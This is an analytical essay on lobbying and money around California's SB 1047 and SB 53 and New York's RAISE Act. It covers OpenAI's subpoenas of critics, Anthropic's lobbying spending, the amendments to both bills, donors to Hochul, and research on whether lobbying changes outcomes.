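OpenAI used subpoenas to try to find out who was funding its critics. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, received one in August 2025, and Encode received one too while it was campaigning for SB 53. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) gives both Calvin's account and OpenAI's. At least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

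The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk. Zvi's *OpenAI #15* recounts that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk had helped found Encode, and asked for any communications between the group and Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Calvin said OpenAI also demanded his communications about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

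OpenAI had an arguable case for asking about funding. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in the lawsuit, and Musk owns a competing AI company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the brief and Encode's partly undisclosed funding raised "legitimate questions", and that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in litigation. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, as saying that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them".

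O'Leary also filed an FPPC complaint accusing another critic, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, of breaking lobbying law and having hidden ties to Musk, according to KCMO Talk Radio's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk*. The coalition had backed a bill that could have obstructed OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI was suspicious partly because the coalition's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple behind the company said they had named it after the street.

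Encode replied that Musk does not fund it and that it would not hand over any documents. Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not responded. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which was also subpoenaed, said he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him. Instead, he said, OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring.

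*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reported that insurers then refused to cover the Midas Project, in at least one case because of the dispute. It also reported that the court was reconsidering its decision to let OpenAI seek this evidence after seeing how much the company wanted. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

OpenAI was right that the public cannot see all of Encode's donors, but it offered little evidence for its suspicion about Musk. Naming donors would also have answered O'Leary's question without disclosing anyone's messages to legislators.

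Lobbying totals do not reflect this dispute, because California does not count either side's legal costs as lobbying. OpenAI's reported total of over $155,000 for 2025 would be the same whether it sent seven subpoenas or none. Encode had three full-time employees, and any time they spent answering a subpoena was time they could not spend on SB 53.

### Anthropic's $200,000 and the charge of regulatory capture

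San Francisco Public Press, citing California lobbying records, reported in early 2026 that Anthropic "spent $200,000 on lobbying to influence" SB 53. CalMatters gives the same figure for all of Anthropic's spending on lobbying the state in 2025. California's forms do not divide spending by bill, so the records could not have supported a claim about SB 53 alone. The $200,000 is at most an upper bound on what Anthropic spent lobbying on the bill that year.

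Even as an upper bound, the total is probably too high, because it runs to December and Newsom signed SB 53 in September. If Anthropic spent the same amount each quarter, about $50,000 of it came after the signing. Its later spending also suggests that SB 53 was not the main cost. In the first half of 2026, after the bill had become law, Anthropic spent nearly $90,000, or about $45,000 a quarter. That is only slightly below its 2025 average, as one would expect if the company was mostly paying a regular fee.

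David Sacks made the opposite charge in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of regulatory capture and wrote that it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The best support for the charge is Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53. It described the bill's requirements as standard practice, and a law that requires what a company already does costs that company little and may cost its competitors more.

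State lobbying spending does not support the "principally responsible" claim about Anthropic. The company reported no lobbying in California in 2024, when SB 1047 went through the legislature. According to Lovely, it offered to support that bill only after extensive changes, the most significant of which would have replaced enforcement before any harm with liability after a catastrophe. It registered to lobby in New York a month after the RAISE Act passed. In 2025 it spent less than a twentieth of what Meta spent on lobbying in Sacramento. Jack Clark also warned that the RAISE Act could hurt smaller companies, which would be odd if Anthropic were trying to burden them.

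Sacks would have had a stronger case if he had pointed to Anthropic's lobbying in Washington. The company spent $1.1 million on federal lobbying in the last quarter of 2025, more than five times its Sacramento total for the year. It lobbied that year partly to stop Congress from barring state AI laws, a ban that OpenAI and Google supported. Anthropic therefore helped keep states free to pass AI laws, even though it did little of the work of passing their bills. Amodei replied to Sacks with a list of ways the company was cooperating with the administration.

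Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action since February 2026, which someone repeating Sacks's accusation today could also cite. The gifts came after he made the accusation, so they cannot show that he was right about 2025, but they make Anthropic one of the largest known funders of campaigning for AI rules.

### Does it help to count lobbyists?

Some campaigners count lobbyists instead of dollars. Tanglis and O'Grady's study for Public Citizen found that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) noted that this would put AI behind only the budget, tax and health care as a subject of federal lobbying. The essay *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* used the same finding to urge donors to fund political advocacy as well as research charities.

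AI safety advocates have debated such counts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. One participant objected to a comparison between 299 corporate lobbyists and a few small safety groups, because outside lobbyists usually have many clients and firms often register anyone who might contact an official. The participant added that OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had used the same lobbying firm in 2024, with some lobbyists working for both. Companies' policy staff also work on antitrust, privacy and child protection, so the teams working on frontier AI might be more evenly matched than the overall counts are. The participant acknowledged that this might have changed since SB 1047.

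The head of an AI safety organisation replied that the 299 measured "how many pairs of eyes" could spot a bill, and that they were very unlikely to all miss one for months. He agreed that total spending would be a better measure. He did not have the companies' figures, but was confident that industry spent much more in Washington.

Shared lobbyists are a serious problem for head counts because they count on both sides. The "pairs of eyes" argument makes sense in Congress, where members introduce thousands of bills and a company can easily overlook one. It applies much less to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which every large AI company knew about.

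*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) repeats an estimate that the equivalent of 15 full-time staff work on AI safety legislation in California. This figure is not comparable to Public Citizen's federal count, which includes anyone who lobbied on AI even once. A fair comparison would need the number of full-time staff that Google, Meta and their trade associations assign to frontier AI bills in Sacramento, which nobody has published.

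### Five checks on a spending claim

1. Which period does it cover? Wu (2025), in *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills*, reported that technology companies spent at least $2.5 million lobbying Sacramento in the first half of 2025. Just five companies spent about $10.3 million over the full year, so anyone who doubled the half-year figure would have been far too low.
2. Which filers does it include? Look for the names. A total for "industry" may include Anthropic or a cryptocurrency firm, and may count a payment from a company to its trade association twice. A total for "safety groups" may include allied groups that work mainly on other issues.
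3. Which bills did the money cover? Google's report for July to September 2024 lists more than 30 bills, the governor's office and several state agencies, with no breakdown, according to LAist. Anyone who gives the whole amount as spending on SB 1047 is quoting an upper bound.
4. Which channel did the money go through? Companies lead by a wide margin in Sacramento lobbying, but election spending looks different. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, described a surge from the safety side that October. Hashim and Irwin found that Leading the Future had reported no new donations for the previous quarter.
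5. Has anyone paid it yet? The American Innovators Network's $250,000 is the value of its contracts in New York, and its payments may have been lower. Pledges are less certain still, as the Brockmans showed when they backed out of a second $25 million for Leading the Future.

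## Whether the money explains what happened to the bills

Legislators passed all three bills, but each outcome was closer to what the technology industry wanted than the original proposal was. Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He signed SB 53 after legislators had cut it twice, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act after legislators agreed to replace most of its text. The industry spent money in each case, but the governors may have wanted lighter rules anyway.

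### What legislators gave up

SB 53 was at its strongest in July 2025, when it went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee with about 260 other bills, according to San Francisco Public Press. That committee decides in private which bills reach the full Assembly. It released SB 53 on 29 August with amendments that weakened it, and legislators cut the bill again on 5 September, a week before the Assembly voted. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

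| Provision | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fine | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Companies with the main duties | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million | Over $100 million spent on computing | Revenue above $500 million |
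| Theft of a model's weights | Must report | Must report if someone dies or is hurt | Must report if it shows a greater risk of critical harm | Must report if someone dies or is hurt |
| Outside audits | From 2030 | None | None | None |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | None | None | Yes | None |

(Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can train away its safeguards.)

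SB 53 also lost its whistleblower protection for contractors and the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered. But one late change made the bill stricter. Until 5 September, it defined a catastrophe as 100 deaths or serious injuries. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, had questioned that number at a hearing, and the final text lowered it to more than 50.

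In New York, Hochul sent legislators her version on 9 December 2025. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), citing people who had seen it, reports that it crossed out the whole RAISE Act and substituted text nearly identical to SB 53. The sponsors had ten days to negotiate. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes what they won back. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, even if they only reasonably believe that one has occurred. Safety plans must explain in "detail" how a developer handles risks, and a new state office oversees the law.

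The sponsors did not recover the ban on releasing dangerous models or the test based on computing costs, which would have covered companies that spend heavily but earn little. Hochul's draft also dropped a rule for companies that use a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

The bill that amended the RAISE Act was S8828, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and a search of New York's lobbying reports should include it.

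### The case that money did it

The changes came soon after the industry's spending and lobbying increased. On 11 August 2025, OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed up to a similar European code or a federal agreement. Two super PACs opposed to AI regulation launched that month, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, and the cuts to SB 53 began on 29 August. In New York, Leading the Future released its first attack advertisement against Alex Bores the same week Hochul sent her draft. Bores took the advertisement as "a message to the governor", according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. Someone who had seen the draft said of Hochul that "the super PAC scared her", according to Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*.

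If that is right, the threat worked before the super PAC had spent much, so the amount it spent would be a poor measure of its influence.

Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047, that it covered only the largest models, is also hard to reconcile with his signing SB 53 a year later. The main duties in SB 53 apply only to the largest companies, as the trade associations pointed out in their letter, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. The two bills differ more clearly in the burden they place on developers, since SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no ban on release and much smaller fines.

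Newsom's decisions in 2025 also fit the money explanation. He vetoed AB 1064, the bill on children's AI companions, after a late surge of lobbying by companies, and signed SB 53, which they fought more quietly, mostly in meetings at Scott Wiener's office. But AB 1064 would have kept some products away from children, while SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A stricter bill attracts more lobbying and gives a governor more reasons to veto it, whether or not the lobbying persuades him.

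There is strong evidence that SB 53's opponents influenced its text, because the committee's own staff said that legislators had made the changes for them. The evidence that money had an influence is weaker, since a company or association can raise a concern in a letter that costs almost nothing. Opponents were also not the only ones involved. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had all taken part in the discussions. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener held talks with TechNet.

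The trade associations did not get everything they asked for either. In September they still wanted 60 days to correct violations and still objected to the $1 million fine and the whistleblower section. In New York, the American Innovators Network and CCIA asked Hochul for a veto, but she signed the bill.

Evidence conflicts on whether Hochul was following the local industry's requests. Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, noted that a representative of Tech:NYC had told the New York Times that it wanted the RAISE Act to look more like California's law. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording in negotiations, and that Hochul's draft went further than it had asked. Both accounts could be accurate if Tech:NYC wanted a law similar to California's with some differences. But if Hochul did go further than Tech:NYC asked, she probably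 had other reasons as well.

### Who gave to Hochul

Hochul was raising money for re-election while she decided on the bill, with help from Bores on one side and Ron Conway and Tech:NYC's president on the other. Dayen's sources suggested that she delayed her decision to raise as much as possible from each side. That would explain the delay, but not which text she chose.

The contributions that can be traced came mostly from the side that wanted stricter rules. LittleSis, a research group that tracks political donors, examined Hochul's filing for July 2025 to January 2026. She had raised more than $5.3 million, of which LittleSis tied at least $202,000 to 17 donors in AI, less than 4 per cent of the total. Fourteen of the people it names work at Anthropic, work on AI safety or policy, or have ties to effective altruism. They gave $195,000 between them, and seven of them gave $18,000 each.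 Lehane and Ann O'Leary of OpenAI, two Google employees, Microsoft's president and Meta itself gave a combined $40,500. (The individual gifts on LittleSis's list add up to slightly more than its total for AI donors, so the figures are approximate.)

Donors who wanted a strong law gave Hochul nearly five times as much as those who opposed one, but got a weaker law than they wanted. They may still have helped to prevent a veto. The known donations therefore do not fit a simple theory that she sold the text to the highest bidder.

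However, LittleSis identified the donors of only about two-thirds of the money. People who attended Conway's event could be among the unidentified donors, or among the investors LittleSis classed under finance. The hosts of fundraisers are even harder to identify. New York's new public financing programme requires candidates to hand over records of each fundraiser, including who held it and what it raised, but Hochul did not enrol. *Hochul Avoids Campaign Matching Funds* (Bragg and Garber, 2026) reports that her office has also refused requests for such documents. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations "have no impact on government decisions".

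An experiment in Congress gives a better idea of what a donation might buy. In Kalla and Broockman (2016), *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, an advocacy group sought meetings with 191 congressional offices about a bill. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the people coming were donors, and told the others only that they were local constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they expected donors. The experiment measured access and did not test whether the meetings changed any votes. By that standard, both sides of the RAISE Act debate had probably spent enough to get access to legislators.

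### The case for other causes

Both governors had reasons besides lobbying to prefer a lighter law. In Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*, Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress predicted the veto of SB 1047 because Newsom saw technology as a "crown jewel" of the state's economy. California is home to 35 of the top 50 AI companies, and a governor who worries about losing them may protect them without being lobbied. In his veto message, Newsom also accepted that the state should act before a catastrophe and might have to act alone, which is consistent with his signing a milder bill the next year.

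Hochul's record since the RAISE Act is mixed. In September 2026, she said the state could require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), which would go beyond the law she had negotiated. On 24 November, she signed a five-year ban on toys with AI chatbots, after vetoing another AI bill (Willard and Campbell, 2026, *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*). She might simply favour rules that protect children over rules for developers.

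The expert report that Newsom commissioned accounts for much of SB 53's design. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the report's three leaders. The report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and it largely avoided legal liability, the most disputed part of SB 1047. Wiener followed the same outline in SB 53.

But the report cannot explain the cuts made in August and September, which moved SB 53 away from the working group's advice. Legislators removed the audits, although the group had stressed independent evaluation. They also raised the revenue threshold to five times its previous level, although the group had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size because small companies can build risky models. Other pressures must have mattered more by then. The changes did not all match the trade associations' requests, either. The associations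 had also objected to a threshold based on company size, although the higher one freed smaller developers from most of the duties.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 may have made the bill easier to sign, because a San Francisco developer was telling Newsom that it could accept the rules. But the endorsement cannot have been enough by itself, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 after Anthropic wrote to him in August 2024 that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". That letter was more hesitant than the SB 53 endorsement, though, and SB 1047 was a stricter bill.

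Hochul also faced a federal threat. President Trump announced in the week of her draft that he would act against state AI laws, and on 11 December he signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge those that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The memo she issued when she signed the bill, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), describes the changes as "clarifications" and does not mention the federal government. Copying a law that companies already had to follow would make it harder to accuse New York of adding to a patchwork of state laws, and Tech:NYC praised the result for that reason. Fear of federal action is a plausible motive for the changes, but nobody has published evidence that it influenced her.

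Andrew Gounardes said only that the governor's office insisted on California's approach and that "we could not get them to see our point of view". His account is consistent with lobbying, caution about Washington or the governor's own preference for California's law.

### Letters against dollars

Counting the organisations that took a position gives another measure of effort besides money.

| Bill | Positions on record | Legislature | Governor |
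|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Opponents ahead by more than 3 to 1 | Passed | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | 54 supporters, 9 opposed or opposed unless amended | Passed after cuts | Signed |
| RAISE Act | 73 of 79 letters in support | Passed | Signed on condition of a rewrite |

The SB 53 count treats Encode's three entries as one. The SB 1047 count comes from a Senate analysis late in the session. Supporters still outnumbered outright opponents by two to one on the Assembly committee's June 2024 list, so the opposition grew quickly that summer. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, told Pluribus News that venture capital firms had mobilised their network of AI companies. By the end, more than 150 organisations and individuals opposed SB 1047.

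The legislature passed SB 1047 anyway. On SB 53 and the RAISE Act, supporters led by about six to one and twelve to one, but they still lost important provisions. The count matches the governors' choices to sign or veto, but not the legislature's vote on SB 1047 or the later changes to the other two bills. The letters may have had little influence even on the governors, because SB 1047 was much stricter than the laws they accepted. Letters take little effort, and an alliance of small nonprofits can send dozens, so the count indicates how widely people cared but not how much any governor stood to lose by ignoring them.

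### What research on lobbying has found

Political scientists have long had trouble finding a strong link between money and success in lobbying. The largest study of the question is *Lobbying and Policy Change* by Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki, Kimball and Leech (2009). They asked Washington lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently, which produced a sample of 98 issues, some obscure and some famous. They identified the competing sides on each issue and followed it for up to four years, spanning the end of the Clinton presidency and the start of Bush's. Policy did not change on about 60 per cent of the issues. The sides' resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure.

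Money can influence policy even when spending totals do not predict which side wins. Rich and poor groups often end up on the same side, which evens out the totals. Existing policy also already reflects wealthy groups' past influence, so its defenders start ahead. McKay (2012), in *Negative Lobbying and Policy Outcomes*, used interviews with Washington lobbyists to estimate that it takes about three and a half lobbyists working for a proposal to offset one working against it.

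Given those findings, the veto of SB 1047 was the ordinary result for a bill that would have created a new kind of regulation, and it is surprising that two frontier AI laws exist.

Other studies have found that lobbying pays in some settings. *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2006) examined universities seeking grants that Congress writes directly into spending bills. Each dollar a university spent on lobbying brought back $11 to $17 if its senator sat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, and $20 to $36 if its representative sat on the House Appropriations Committee. Without either, the return was close to zero.

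In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2016) estimated that lobbying on energy bills in Congress in 2007 and 2008 changed a bill's probability of passing by only a very small amount. Yet the average return on the spending was over 130 per cent, because the bills were worth so much to the companies. If a law would cost a developer $100 million, cutting its chance of passing by one percentage point is worth $1 million, so the developer could sensibly spend several hundred thousand dollars on lobbying that would change the outcome only about one time in 100.

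Heavy spending by Meta or Google is therefore weak evidence that the spending decided anything. These studies also mostly measure whether a policy passed or a grant was awarded, while the dispute over SB 53 and the RAISE Act is largely about the contents of the final text. Lobbying could have little effect on whether bills pass but a large effect on their fines and definitions. All four studies are about Congress, whereas in California and New York a governor can veto bills.

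### Why three bills cannot settle it

*Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2014) explains the main obstacle to measuring the effect of lobbying. Organisations choose when to lobby, and their reasons also affect the result. If companies spend most on the bills that threaten them most, and governors dislike those bills anyway, spending will appear to cause vetoes. If companies spend most when they expect to lose, effective lobbying will look useless.

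The three frontier AI bills do not solve this problem, because they are not independent tests. Wiener wrote SB 53 in response to the veto of SB 1047, and Hochul's draft copied SB 53, which is why both states have the same $1 million fine. Money spent in Sacramento could therefore have weakened a law in Albany without appearing in any New York lobbying report. There is also no comparison case, since no frontier AI bill in either state reached a governor without organised industry opposition.

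A better test would compare a bill's amendments with dated requests from lobbyists. In 2024, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal proposed fining social media companies up to $1 million for harming children, and a Senate committee lowered the fines and made the companies harder to hold liable. Pluribus News found that the amendments closely followed Meta's recommendations. SB 53 could be tested the same way, because the trade associations mention a letter they sent on 12 July 2025, weeks before the first round of cuts. Legislative officials refused to release Wiener's correspondence with industry representatives, but the Assembly releases formal position letters on request, according to Cai. If the August and September amendments follow the July letter clause by clause, the associations probably shaped the text; otherwise, the changes more likely came from the governor's office or from companies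 that sent no public letters.

New York's lists of the officials lobbied could also be checked for a rise in paid contact with Hochul's office before 9 December 2025. A rise would support the lobbying explanation, especially if the companies involved had asked for California's text.

A researcher would need many more bills to estimate the effect of money itself. Legislators in both states have considered dozens of AI bills since 2023, and a dataset of the bills' texts, the positions taken on them and each filer's spending could show whether bills with richer opponents lose more provisions than similar bills without them. The researcher would also need differences in spending that have nothing to do with the bills. Google's fight over payments to news publishers in the summer of 2024 might provide such a difference, because it brought a surge of lobbying money to Sacramento for a reason unrelated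 to AI. If other bills that Google opposed that summer did unusually badly, the extra money may have helped defeat them.
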